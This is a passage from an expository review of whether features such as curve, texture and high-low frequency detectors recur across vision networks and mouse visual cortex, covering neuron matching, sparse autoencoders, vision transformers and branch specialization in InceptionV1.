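Σ activation(xᵢ) + α · Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · (smallest distance between any two images),

where P is a separate model's estimate of how natural an image looks. The researchers raise λ until the average activation would fall below 90% of its maximum, and then look at the images. They use the smallest distance because the average would be high even if the images formed two tight clusters.

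In VGG-19, a network contemporary with InceptionV1, early neurons are very tolerant of variation in the images they respond to. At one layer that researchers examined closely, they could make the images at least twice as different from each other, and sometimes up to 100 times, while keeping at least 90% of the activation. A network with the same architecture but random weights did not show this tolerance, so VGG-19 learns it.

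Cadena and colleagues found two kinds of tolerance. Some neurons detect a texture and don't care where it lies. To measure this, the researchers synthesized an image twice as wide as the neuron's receptive field, so that every crop from it would activate the neuron as much as possible, and computed

shift score = (average activation over all crops) / (average activation over the diverse images).

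A neuron whose response doesn't depend on position scores close to 1. Other neurons detect a shape in a fixed place but still respond when it has small local distortions, so blending two of a neuron's preferred images gives a third that also activates it.

Many neurons in the early layers of ResNet-50 tolerate local distortions, but the researchers found "basically no" neurons there that respond to a texture regardless of its position. They found this even though the layers they compared had similar receptive fields, and both networks were trained on ImageNet and classify about equally well.

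This is the best evidence against a strong version of universality for early layers, but InceptionV1 was not part of the comparison. Its complex Gabor detectors in conv2d1 tolerate some shift, which makes it look more like VGG-19, but nobody has applied the same measurement to it. Each score also describes a single neuron, as Cadena and colleagues acknowledge when they write that the two networks differ in their "canonical directions". Several position-sensitive neurons can combine into a signal that does not depend on position. This may be why Schubert and colleagues still found a general fine-texture factor in a ResNet, since each factor sums over many channels. If so, the two networks have a similar feature, but in one of them it is spread over several neurons.

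Networks may also achieve tolerance to size in different ways. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) studied how a small residual network does this. Each block in such a network adds its input to its output, a connection that InceptionV1 lacks. Longon hypothesized that a channel's input might carry a small version of a feature and the block might compute a larger version, so that the sum would respond to both.

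A channel counted if enlarging the input's preferred image raised the activation of the block's output before the sum, and if the activations that the two preferred images produced after the sum were within a factor of 1.5 of each other. In two of the blocks, about 18% of channels met both conditions (23 of 128 and 46 of 256), while the other blocks had few or none. Longon then replaced these channels' activations with their averages and measured accuracy on enlarged photographs. Relative to photographs at normal size, accuracy fell slightly more than it did after removing random channels.

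Longon notes that the effect was small and that the conditions rely entirely on optimized images. Still, the mechanism can't exist in InceptionV1, so the curve detectors there must get their tolerance for different radii in some other way. Curve detectors in two networks could therefore have the same tuning curve for size without having the same weights. Longon also remarks that the circuits of architectures other than InceptionV1 had remained largely unexplored.

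### Counting matches between neurons

None of these studies gives the share of neurons in one network that have a counterpart in another. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had measured that in *Convergent Learning*, five years before *Zoom In*. They trained four networks based on AlexNet on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights, and the networks' accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. For each neuron in one network, they then found the most correlated neuron in the same layer of another, using the ImageNet validation images.

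| Layer | Neurons | No partner above 0.5 | Partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 83% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 63% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 37% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 8% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 25% |

About 35% of the 1,376 neurons have a partner. The criterion is lenient, since at a correlation of 0.5 one neuron's activation accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's. The figures also come from one pair of networks with the same architecture, and networks with different architectures would presumably match less well. AlexNet's high-low frequency detectors are in its second layer, where most neurons have partners, so that family can appear in several networks even though most neurons in the whole network do not have partners.

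Li and colleagues also tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons predicted a neuron nearly as well as the whole layer did, and in the second layer the average was 2.5. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons they did not fully understand. They concluded that the networks share small groups of directions but not the particular neurons that span them. For example, one network might represent faces with six neurons and another with five, which would leave at least one of the six without its own match.

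*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compared groups of neurons rather than individual neurons, again in networks that differed only in their random initialization. It found very little similarity in most convolutional layers and almost none in deep networks.

Studies that compare whole layers find much more similarity between networks. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes results in which early layers learn similar representations across training runs, and intermediate layers are strikingly similar even between networks trained with and without labels. These methods measure whether the same images have similar representations in both layers, and the result hardly depends on how each layer distributes information among its neurons. Suppose one network has two neurons with independent activations a and b of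 equal variance, and another has neurons that carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The two layers contain the same information, but no neuron in one correlates above 0.71 with any neuron in the other. A catalogue of neurons could therefore fail to transfer between such networks, even though a catalogue of features would transfer.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looks for concepts that very different models share. It covers eight vision models, including three versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, two transformers and several image generators. The method runs the same images through a generator and a classifier, and keeps a pair of neurons, one from each network, if each is among the other's five most correlated neurons. A concept counts as shared if the same generator neuron has a partner in every other model. From 1,600 generated images, the method typically found around 50 concepts, including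 contours, shading, skin tone and object parts.

Even with several neurons per concept, the fifty shared concepts would make up only a small part of a ResNet-50, which has more than 20,000 convolutional channels. But the generated images limited what the search could find. The matching rule also has no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be matched on a weak correlation if no other pairing is stronger. The generator let the researchers go beyond correlation by making images that activated the matched neurons. One shared concept had seemed to be "hat", until they made several such images and found that the common element was the colour red.

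Some of the matches might be due to chance, because the search picks the best of many thousands of pairs. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran a similar search on untrained networks and found very few matches. Their networks were transformers, but the search probably produces few chance matches in convolutional networks too.

### Matching features instead of neurons

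If neurons store features in superposition, a low rate of matching between neurons is what one would expect even when two networks represent exactly the same features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out how large the effect is. Let one network have a neuron for a single feature, and let the closest neuron in the other mix *n* independent features in equal parts. Their correlation is then

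1/√n,

which is 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. By the threshold of Li and colleagues, a neuron that mixes four features would have no partner among pure neurons, even if all four features had a neuron of their own in the other network. Two mixed neurons can also miss each other. If one network pairs features as (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the other as (2, 3) and (4, 5), each neuron overlaps with its best partner in only one feature.

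The 2015 data partly fit this explanation. Matches became rare in the deeper layers, and polysemantic neurons become common in the deeper layers of InceptionV1. But the last convolutional layer matched better than the one before it, which the explanation doesn't predict.

Longon and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Pairs that differed only in their random start arranged their shared features differently, and hardly any neuron in one had a good match in the other. When the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared the autoencoders' features instead, the matching scores rose sharply for the two larger sizes. They fell for the smallest, probably because the two networks had kept different features. The same procedure improved the match in deep layers of ImageNet networks that differed only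 in their random start. Sparse, high-dimensional activations could raise the score by themselves, so for the artificial networks the researchers also tried autoencoders with random weights as a control.

This supports universality of features rather than of neurons, which is also how Olah and colleagues had phrased the claim. It doesn't show that all the unmatched neurons in earlier studies contained shared features. The autoencoders' features did not match perfectly even in the artificial networks, where the researchers knew the right answer. Networks with different architectures would be a harder test.

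*Complete or Sparse* (2026) compares VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two transformers, and automatically scores how interpretable each neuron is. In all twelve ordered pairs of networks, neurons with higher scores tended to have closer counterparts in the other network. This would help explain why the InceptionV1 group kept finding its feature families in other networks while broad counts found so few matches. People who study the neurons they can understand will tend to select the ones that recur, so the rest of the network may be less universal than the catalogue suggests.

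*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) extracts 50 dimensions from each of 162 models and measures how consistently each of the 8,100 dimensions reappears in the other models. Some dimensions are interpretable and recur across models, while others are specific to one model or a few. This looks most like the in-between world that Olah and colleagues described, although the dimensions summarize a model's representation of objects and are not the neurons or circuits they had in mind.

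### Comparing the weights themselves

Comparing two networks' weights entry by entry doesn't work, because each training run orders its channels differently. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) separate the spatial part of the weights from the channel part, align the networks without matching individual neurons, and compare the main directions along which the weights vary. These directions appeared to be the same in a range of layers across networks trained on different collections of natural images. All the networks were of the VGG type, so the result is better evidence that the directions persist across training images than across architectures.

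A broader claim concerns depthwise-separable networks, in which each spatial filter covers a single channel. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes earlier work that sorted millions of these filters and found that they fall into a few clusters. Most look like a smooth blob or the slope of one, with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. The "master key filters hypothesis" is that these shapes form regardless of dataset, architecture or depth.

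If that is right, it weakens one part of the evidence on high-low frequency detectors. Their spatial patterns are also positive on one side and negative on the other, and Schubert and colleagues remarked that some columns of weights resembled the Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges. If networks produce this shape for many purposes, it would appear in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 anyway. The stronger evidence is that the detectors' input channels sort into fine and coarse texture in each network, which a general preference for certain filter shapes would not produce.

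Curve detectors would allow a more demanding test. The rules used to build the copy by hand describe the whole circuit, so researchers could check layer by layer whether AlexNet or a ResNet builds its curve detectors the same way. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

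## Tests in vision transformers, image-text models and animal brains

Most of the evidence for universality comes from convolutional networks, and features that recur in them could result from their shared design. Vision transformers and animal brains are harder tests because they are built differently.

### Patches, attention and a running sum

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. ViT-B/16, a common version, cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide, and uses 768 numbers per patch. In each layer, every patch first collects information from all the others in a step called attention, in proportions computed from the patches' contents. A small network then processes each patch separately. Both steps add their output to the patch's list instead of replacing it, and this running sum is called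 the residual stream.

In InceptionV1 the ReLU acts on each channel separately, which makes the channel a natural unit to study. The residual stream has almost nothing of this kind. If *x* is a patch's list and a layer reads it through a table of weights W, then for any rotation R

(W R⁻¹)(R x) = W x.

Rotating every list of activations in the network and adjusting the weights to match would leave its answers unchanged, except for the effect of a rescaling step that treats coordinates separately. Little in training therefore pushes a feature to line up with a single coordinate. A researcher could check all 768 coordinates and find only mixtures of features, even if every feature corresponded to a single direction.

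Researchers at first applied the InceptionV1 methods to newer models more or less directly. OpenAI's group examined CLIP neuron by neuron in 2021, and Ghiasi and colleagues made optimized images for vision transformers in 2022. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the 2025 study that found a progression from lines to curves, relies on real images instead, because optimized ones tend to be harder to interpret in transformers.

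That study searched for directions by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer of three models: a ViT-B/16 trained to classify ImageNet images, DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels, and CLIP's image encoder. The researchers labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. For each feature, they looked at the patches, whole images and ImageNet categories that activated it most, assigned it to a group such as line, colour, texture or object, and cross-checked the labels. In blind ratings, people found these features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer.

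The features also gave a better account of the models' decisions. For 1,500 photographs, the researchers kept only the most important units at each layer, set the others to their typical values, and measured how much of the score for the correct category survived:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (score with the whole model − score with nothing).

| Model | Random neurons | Best neurons | Random features | Best features |
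|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 25% | 61% | 30% | 94% |
| DINOv2 | 25% | 43% | 28% | 85% |
| CLIP | 25% | 32% | 27% | 82% |

The figures are averages over circuits of different sizes. In CLIP, choosing the best neurons was barely better than choosing neurons at random, while choosing the best features worked well. Part of this gap probably arises because an autoencoder allows only a few features to be active at once, so a small set of them can hold more of the relevant information. But that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

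### Curve and position detectors in a transformer

The researchers tested for curve detectors with the radial tuning curve, which the InceptionV1 group had devised to plot a neuron's response around a circle of orientations. They drew images with a curve in each patch, varied its angle and curvature, and recorded each feature's strongest response at each angle. In the second layer of the ViT, each curve feature responded to a particular angle, and together the features covered the full circle.

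The drawn curves had to fit inside a 16-pixel patch, so the closest counterparts in InceptionV1 are probably the tiny curve neurons of conv2d2, whose receptive fields are only slightly wider, rather than the ten neurons of mixed3b. The researchers kept only the strongest response at each angle, so their plots don't show how the response changes with curvature, which the InceptionV1 group had measured separately.

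One of the circuits they traced leads to a feature in layer 3, counting from 0, for the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed a line detector in layer 1, which feeds a curve detector in layer 2, and the layer-3 feature draws on both lines and curves. To estimate the importance of a connection from an earlier feature *u* to a later feature *d*, the researchers calculated

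effect ≈ (change in the target per unit of d) × (change in d per unit of u) × (u − typical value of u),

where the target is the activation they want to explain. They described the circuit as mechanistically similar to InceptionV1's.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the original circuit. To keep the diagrams small, the researchers averaged each feature over all the patches, which discards position. In InceptionV1, the positions of the large weights were the most convincing evidence. The transformer diagram shows that lines contribute to curves, but not that the network detects them at the right places along the curve. It also treats attention and the small networks as a single step, so it doesn't show which of them combines the lines into curves.

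Early features in the ViT also depend on the patch grid. One feature in layer 0 detects L-shaped corners, but it stops responding when a corner is split between patches. Convolutional filters have no patch boundaries, so a catalogue of InceptionV1's early neurons would only partly describe this feature.

Position detectors have no obvious counterpart in the InceptionV1 catalogue. A transformer receives the location of each patch as part of its input, since attention alone would treat the patches as an unordered collection. The researchers searched for features that respond to location by computing

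I = (1/T) · Σ [ f_p · log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) · log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ],

where T is the number of patches, f_p is how often the feature fires at position p, and f is how often it fires overall. A feature that fires equally often everywhere scores 0. One that always fires in a single row of a 14-row grid, and never elsewhere, scores about 0.26 with natural logarithms. The researchers counted anything above 0.05 as a position detector.

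In early layers these features pick out rows, columns or single patches, and in later layers they cover vaguer areas. Together they cover the whole image. They also contribute to other features, such as one in layer 3 that responds to the left side of an object.

### One dictionary for several models

Finding curve features in a transformer still depends on a person noticing that they resemble InceptionV1's. A newer approach trains a single autoencoder on several models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) did this for DINOv2, a ViT trained on ImageNet categories, and SigLIP, which like CLIP learned from images paired with text. It used only the final layer of each model and a dictionary of 6,144 concepts.

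At each training step, they picked one of the models at random and turned its activations into a short list of concept strengths. Three separate decoders then had to reconstruct the activations of all three models from that one list. If Z is the list computed from the chosen model, the loss is

loss = Σ ‖Aⱼ − Z · Dⱼ‖, summed over the models j,

where Aⱼ are the activations of model j and Dⱼ is its own table of directions. A concept that helps to reconstruct only one model saves less than one that helps with all three, so training favours shared concepts.

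Thasarathan and colleagues then measured how evenly each concept fired across the models, using a score that is 1 if the concept fires equally often in all three and 0 if it fires in only one. Over 1,000 concepts scored at or near 1. A second group scored around 0.6, which is about what a concept used equally by two models would score (log 2 / log 3 = 0.63). Few concepts fired in only one model.

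| Where the concept fired | Examples |
|---|---|
| All three models | Yellow, blue, curves, crosses, round objects, thin wiry objects, foreground against background, dog faces, bolts, keypads |
| DINOv2 only | Lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted views, upward slopes in the background, the top face of a box |
| SigLIP only | Both an object and its written name |

The unshared concepts make sense given how the models were trained. DINOv2 learned to match different crops and views of one image, which rewards attention to geometry, while SigLIP learned to connect images with words. The shared concepts also differed between models. When Thasarathan and colleagues optimized an image for the curve concept in each model, DINOv2's image had larger curves than the other models' images.

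A concept can fire equally often in all three models but on different patches, so the researchers also computed, for each model, the share of a concept's firings that coincided with firings in both other models. This share was between 50% and 80% for roughly the 100 most important concepts and declined steadily for less important ones. It averaged 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

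They concluded that the most important concepts are also the most universal, because a concept's importance correlated with its number of joint firings (r = 0.63, and 0.89 among concepts with more than 1,000 joint firings). Some of this correlation is automatic, because they measured importance by average activation, and a rare concept has both a low average activation and few joint firings.

Correlated neurons are a more serious problem. Olah and colleagues pointed out that a fur detector and a dog detector would look alike on most photographs. The shared loss could merge two such features into one concept, because the strength of either would help predict the other. The optimized images suggest this happens at least occasionally. For one concept that looked like brown grass on real photographs, some models' optimized images also contained birds.

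Only 38% of the ViT's concepts, 26% of DINOv2's and 23% of SigLIP's had a close match in an autoencoder trained on that model alone. Thasarathan and colleagues took this as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses, but it could also mean that joint training alters the concepts to fit all three models. The study's baseline used random directions, so it doesn't show how well two autoencoders trained separately on the same model would match.

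*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each model a private dictionary as well as the shared one, to hold features that don't transfer. It tests this split by using one model's representation to retrieve its match among another's, without further training. Shared features did this up to a hundred times better than the baselines, while private features performed close to random guessing. This is a good check that the split worked, but it doesn't identify which visual features are shared.

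The 2025 dictionary did not include InceptionV1 or any other convolutional network. It also used the final layer, which is the least relevant one for comparison with early vision. The shared curve concept is encouraging, but a dictionary trained on mixed3b together with an early transformer layer would be a much more direct test.

### Curvature in area V4

Neuroscientists studied responses to curves long before anyone looked for them in InceptionV1. V4 is an area about midway along the pathway that primates use to recognize shapes, and many of its neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline. For example, a neuron might respond to shapes with a sharp point on the left.

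Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, checked whether units in AlexNet do the same. They reused 362 images from an earlier experiment on V4, made by rotating 51 simple shapes, and fitted each unit's responses with the model that describes V4 neurons. For a piece of outline with curvature *c* at angle *a* around the shape's centre, the preference is

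exp(−(c − μc)² / 2σc²) · exp(−(a − μa)² / 2σa²),

where μc and μa are the preferred curvature and angle, and the σ values set how quickly the response falls off. Unit 113 in AlexNet's second layer preferred sharp points at 135 degrees, the upper left, with σa = 23 degrees. By the formula, a sharp point facing directly left would get about 15% of its maximum.

This unit's responses had a correlation of 0.78 with the fitted model, compared with 0.76 for a V4 neuron with a similar preference. Across AlexNet, the best units fitted about as well as the best V4 neurons, although V4 did somewhat better as a population after a correction for noise in the recordings. The tuning mostly comes from training, because in a network with random weights only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the upper range found in V4. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among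 the shapes, the fit almost disappeared.

But V4 neurons also keep their shape preferences when a shape moves within their receptive field, and units in AlexNet's early layers don't. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, unit 113's overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but its shape preferences changed completely. The typical unit tolerated shifts about as well as the 39 V4 neurons in the comparison only from the fifth layer on.

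Pospisil and colleagues did not test InceptionV1. A neuron in its mixed3b layer that prefers "(" would respond to the left edge of a centred disc, so the V4 model might fit it quite well. But if the disc moved, its left edge would no longer line up with the neuron's weights, and the neuron would probably respond to some other shape instead. Curve detectors could plausibly contribute to V4's tuning, but this evidence isn't enough to call them the same feature.

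### High and low frequencies in the mouse

High-low frequency detectors, unlike curve detectors, might provide a new prediction about brains. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that some neuroscientists had suggested looking for them in animals. Olah and colleagues thought that finding a feature first in an artificial network and then in biology would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality.

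In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (February 2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues described something similar in mice. They were studying which changes to an image leave a neuron's response intact, not testing the suggestion, and they mention high-low frequency detectors only when discussing their results.

The experiment took two days. On the first, awake mice saw 5,100 ImageNet photographs for half a second each while the researchers recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, V1. Overnight, the researchers trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. For each chosen neuron, they used the networks to find the image with the highest predicted response, and 20 more images that kept at least 85% of that response while differing from each other as much as possible. This extends the method Cadena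 and colleagues used on VGG-19. On the second day, the researchers showed the mice these images and recorded the same neurons again.

Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts. One part responded only to a fixed pattern, while the other responded to a texture even when the texture shifted. The researchers built images to match this structure, keeping the fixed part of the most effective image and filling the rest with random crops of a texture. Some later tests used the animals, and others used only networks in place of the animals.

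| Test | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Varied images compared with the single best image | Live mice | 75% of the response |
| Fixed pattern plus texture, compared with the varied images | Live mice | 86% |
| Texture everywhere, compared with the varied images | Live mice | 31% |
| Which part prefers finer detail | Model-made images | The texture part in 77% of neurons, the fixed part in 5% |
| Outlines of birds cut from photographs and filled with stripes | Model | 99% of neurons preferred a boundary to a uniform pattern |

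In the last test, 39% of neurons preferred a boundary where only the fineness of the stripes changed, 22% preferred one where only their orientation changed, and 38% preferred one where both changed. Simulated classic simple and complex cells mostly preferred a single uniform pattern.

The evidence for the division into two parts is strong. Control images produced much weaker responses in the mice, even though they were closer to the best image, pixel for pixel, than the varied ones were. Electrode recordings and predictive networks with a different architecture gave results similar to the imaging. The preference for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns is less secure because it depends on the networks' predictions for striped bird outlines, which the mice never saw and which are unlike the photographs the networks learned from.

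The mouse neurons also differ from InceptionV1's detectors, which accept generic texture on both sides. In the mouse, the coarse side needs a particular pattern in a particular place, and shifting it lowers the response. Ding and colleagues compare the structure of single neurons, not whole families that cover every angle. Both the mouse neurons and InceptionV1's detectors can be described as boundary detectors with a bias towards finer detail on one side, but this description is looser than the one Schubert, Voss and colleagues gave.

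The prediction has turned out roughly right, though it was never precise enough to be clearly wrong. The early layers of InceptionV1 contain dozens of groups of neurons, and some would resemble something in V1 by chance. But the mouse researchers found the two-part structure in a broad search that wasn't looking for this feature, so wishful matching is less likely. The most natural explanation is that objects often have finer or coarser texture than their surroundings, and that both systems have come to use this cue. If so, this is evidence that natural images lead very different systems to similar features. It wouldn't show that InceptionV1 is especially brain-like, since AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 have the same detectors, or that its other neurons have counterparts in animals.

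A similar response also does not show that the wiring is similar. Ding and colleagues studied wiring using a data set that combines recordings from a mouse with an electron-microscope map of the connections between its neurons. They compared 706 connected pairs of neurons with 18,162 pairs that ran close together without connecting. The receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation in its images than the sending one, and the difference was slightly larger in connected pairs (0.16 against 0.14 on their index). InceptionV1's complex Gabor detectors are built in a comparable way, from simpler filters that each tolerate less variation.

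The comparison covers only 19 sending neurons and measures tolerance in general. To test the high-low frequency circuit, researchers would have to find the inputs to a two-part neuron and check whether those for one side prefer fine texture and those for the other prefer coarse texture. Ding and colleagues expect that more complete maps will make it possible to study how several inputs together produce such a neuron.

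## What came from the architecture, the training recipe and the copy of the weights

Features that also appear in other networks, or in mice, probably have a lot to do with what photographs look like. Some of InceptionV1's features have more specific causes. Google trained the network in 2014, before several now-standard training methods were common, on a photograph collection with many dogs. Most of its layers consist of parallel branches, and it discards position by averaging at the end. Several different networks share the name InceptionV1, and not all of them contain the neurons in the catalogue.

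### A messy first layer

In every vision network that the Circuits group had examined, the first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. This is also true of conv2d0, the first layer of InceptionV1, but its filters are imperfect versions of the usual ones, and the group called them "messy". The group had no way of knowing why, but guessed that the error signal had reached the early layers only weakly during training.

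Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the network's error would change if that weight did. For a weight in the first layer, the gradient contains one factor for each step between that layer and the output:

dE/dw = dE/da₂₂ · da₂₂/da₂₁ · … · da₂/da₁ · da₁/dw,

where E is the error and aₙ is the output of layer n. If the 21 factors between layers averaged 0.8, an invented figure, only about 1% of the signal would reach the first layer. Batch normalization, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, rescales each channel to a steady average and spread, and this helps to keep the signal from fading. Adam, a rule for updating weights, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with a weak gradient still moves a normal distance. InceptionV1 predates the wide adoption of both.

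The group compared conv2d0 with the first layer of a later Google version of InceptionV1, from the TF-Slim code library. That version has batch normalization, and its filters look crisper. The comparison fits the guess, but it doesn't isolate the effect of batch normalization, because Google trained the later version from scratch and changed other parts of the design as well. The designers had added two extra classifiers to counter weak gradients and later found that one of them was unnecessary. That finding doesn't settle the matter either, because untidy filters may reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all.

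The untidiness did not prevent the pairing of opposite Gabor filters that conv2d1 depends on.

### Dogs in the training data

Some neurons in mixed3b respond to a parting in fur. They combine fur detectors from mixed3a, placed so that the hairs converge along a line. The group described this circuit as probably quite specific to ImageNet, whose many dog breeds often differ mainly in coat, ears and snout. Those breeds presumably also explain the dog-head detectors in later layers.

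This is an inference from the list of categories, and nobody in the group tested it by training the same architecture without animals. A fair test would be to look for fur partings in one of the existing copies trained on photographs of places. The dog images also seem to have affected neurons that detect other things, such as the boundary neuron 3b:376, which a sparse autoencoder split into a general feature and one for fur. A network trained on street scenes would probably learn only the general one.

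### Branch specialization

In a layer without branches, a given feature is equally likely to form in any channel. When parallel branches divide the layer, features of one kind often gather in one branch, a pattern that Voss, Goh and colleagues called "branch specialization" in their 2021 paper of the same name. The oldest example they knew of is in AlexNet, whose designers split its first two layers between two graphics processors. Black-and-white Gabor filters formed on one processor and low-frequency colour detectors on the other.

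The proposed cause is a feedback loop. If the first step of one branch happens to carry slightly more colour information than the other branches do, the next step in that branch can build colour features more easily than other features. Once it does, training strengthens the colour signals in the first step. Voss and colleagues offered this as an intuition and did not test it.

In InceptionV1 the clearest cases are in the branches with 5×5 filters, which are small parts of their layers.

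| Branch | Neurons | What gathers there |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a, 5×5 | 32 of 256 | Colour detectors, including all 9 that distinguish black and white from colour |
| mixed3b, 5×5 | 96 of 480 | All 30 curve-related neurons (curves, circles, spirals and so on), and more than its share of boundary, eye and fur detectors |
| mixed4a, 5×5 | 48 of 508 (512 in the 2014 design) | Complex shapes and 3D geometry, with no full classification of the layer to check against |

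If the nine black-and-white detectors had landed in mixed3a at random, the probability of finding all of them in this branch would be

(32/256) · (31/255) · … · (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

For the thirty curve-related neurons, the same calculation gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²³. Voss and colleagues reported the two probabilities as below 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²⁰. The calculation assumes that someone chose the families before looking at the branches, but Olah noticed the pattern while browsing neurons in an early version of Microscope. Even after correcting for a search through several hundred combinations of family and branch, the larger probability would still be below one in a million.

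The pattern is also visible in the neurons' numbers. A module concatenates its branches in a fixed order, so the 5×5 branch of mixed3b holds channels 320 to 415. The curve detector 3b:379, the double curve detector 3b:359 and the whisker detector 3b:372 are all in that range.

Filter size is a rival explanation, because the 5×5 branch is the narrowest convolutional branch in these layers and also has the largest filters, which suit curves. Voss and colleagues replied that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with similar features at the same scale. If filter size decided everything, the 5×5 branch should contain curves in mixed3a and colour in mixed3b, but neither is there. This is a good argument that filter size isn't the only cause, though it doesn't show how much filter size contributes. TF-Slim's version of InceptionV1 offers a simple test that nobody seems to have run. Its branch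 that should have 5×5 filters has 3×3 filters instead, like the wider branch beside it. If the curve neurons gather in the narrow branch there too, filter size can't be the reason.

### Specialization in other networks

AlexNet's split between colour and black and white reappears whenever researchers retrain the network. It also appears in other architectures whose first layers have two branches, and in networks trained on the scene photographs of Places. The evidence for later layers is weaker. AlexNet's later layers show only dozens of small clusters, and Voss and colleagues found it hard to be sure they weren't seeing patterns in noise. They had the impression that branches specializing in curves are common, but the 5×5 branch of mixed3b is the only one they studied carefully.

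Residual networks have no labelled branches, but their blocks can act like branches. With two blocks f₁ and f₂, the output is

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)),

so both blocks add their results to the same sum. In very deep networks of this kind, such as the 152-layer ResNet, the blocks typically specialize. One hypothesis is that in such a deep network a block's exact position hardly matters, so the blocks behave more like parallel branches than like successive layers.

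Branching may only make visible a division that training produces anyway. To check this, Voss and colleagues examined the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They took absolute values, since a strong inhibitory weight connects two neurons as much as a strong excitatory one, and used singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in which neurons connect to which. As an invented example, suppose each colour filter has weights of size 3 to later colour neurons and 1 to later black-and-white neurons, and black-and-white filters have the reverse. With two filters of each kind, subtracting the average of 2 leaves a table of only +1 and −1. A single pattern that assigns +1 to colour and −1 to black and white in both layers reproduces this table exactly.

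In the real weights of copies trained on ImageNet and on Places, the largest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next appeared to be frequency, meaning how fine the detail is. This suggested that a first layer with four branches should divide by frequency as well as colour. Voss and colleagues built a small network with such a layer, and its branches held high-frequency black and white, mid-frequency mostly black and white, mid-frequency colour, and low-frequency colour. This matched the prediction, though in one small network whose branches people had to label by eye.

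In *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, Brokman and Gilboa (2022) noted that earlier observations of specialization had been qualitative, and set out to explain mathematically how gradient descent causes it. They also showed that image-generating networks with branches divide pictures of animals into fur, whiskers and spots without being instructed to, so specialization also occurs in networks that do not classify images.

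The neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes wrote in a comment on the Distill article that they were most struck by the absence of branch-specific rules. Many of their colleagues would expect each area of the neocortex to need its own developmental mechanism.

### Specialization in features rather than neurons

Each neuron belongs to one branch, but a feature made of several neurons can extend over all four. After training autoencoders on single branches, Gorton trained one on all of mixed3b and measured how much of each feature's positive weight lies in the 5×5 branch. According to the appendix of *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, the most specialized feature has about 80% of its positive weight there, some features have almost none, and many are best understood as spread over several branches. Curve detectors are disproportionately common among the most concentrated features,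 which agrees with the 2021 count. No feature is confined to the 5×5 branch, so studying that branch alone misses part of even the most concentrated curve feature.

In Gorton's preliminary results for later layers, features in mixed4e looked much like those in mixed3b, but only a small fraction of features in mixed5b were concentrated in the 5×5 branch.

For mixed4a to mixed4e, Bozoukov used k-sparse autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active at each position. The 5×5 features he found in mixed4a responded to complex geometric shapes, as Voss and colleagues had supposed. In the next four layers, the 5×5 features mostly responded to animals. In mixed4d, colour features had much of their weight in the 1×1 branch. He argued that specialization carries over from layer to layer, so that 5×5 branches feed other 5×5 branches. The architecture doesn't require this, because every branch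 takes input from all the channels of the previous module.

How strong this evidence is depends on a detail of the arithmetic. Bozoukov describes a mixed4c feature as specialized because about 40% of its "total norm" comes from the 5×5 branch. That branch has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, or 12.5%. If the percentage is a share of the summed weights, an evenly spread feature would score 12.5%, and 40% is a strong concentration. But a norm is usually the square root of a sum of squares, and then an evenly spread feature would score

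√(64/512) ≈ 35%,

so that 40% would hardly differ from no specialization. He doesn't define the norm. The same doubt applies to the animal features of mixed4d, most of which scored between 40% and 60%. Gorton's 80% is safe either way, since the corresponding baselines for mixed3b are 20% and 45%.

The bottleneck inside each branch may also affect what researchers find, and may have sharpened the two factors described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*.

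### Stripes in the last layer

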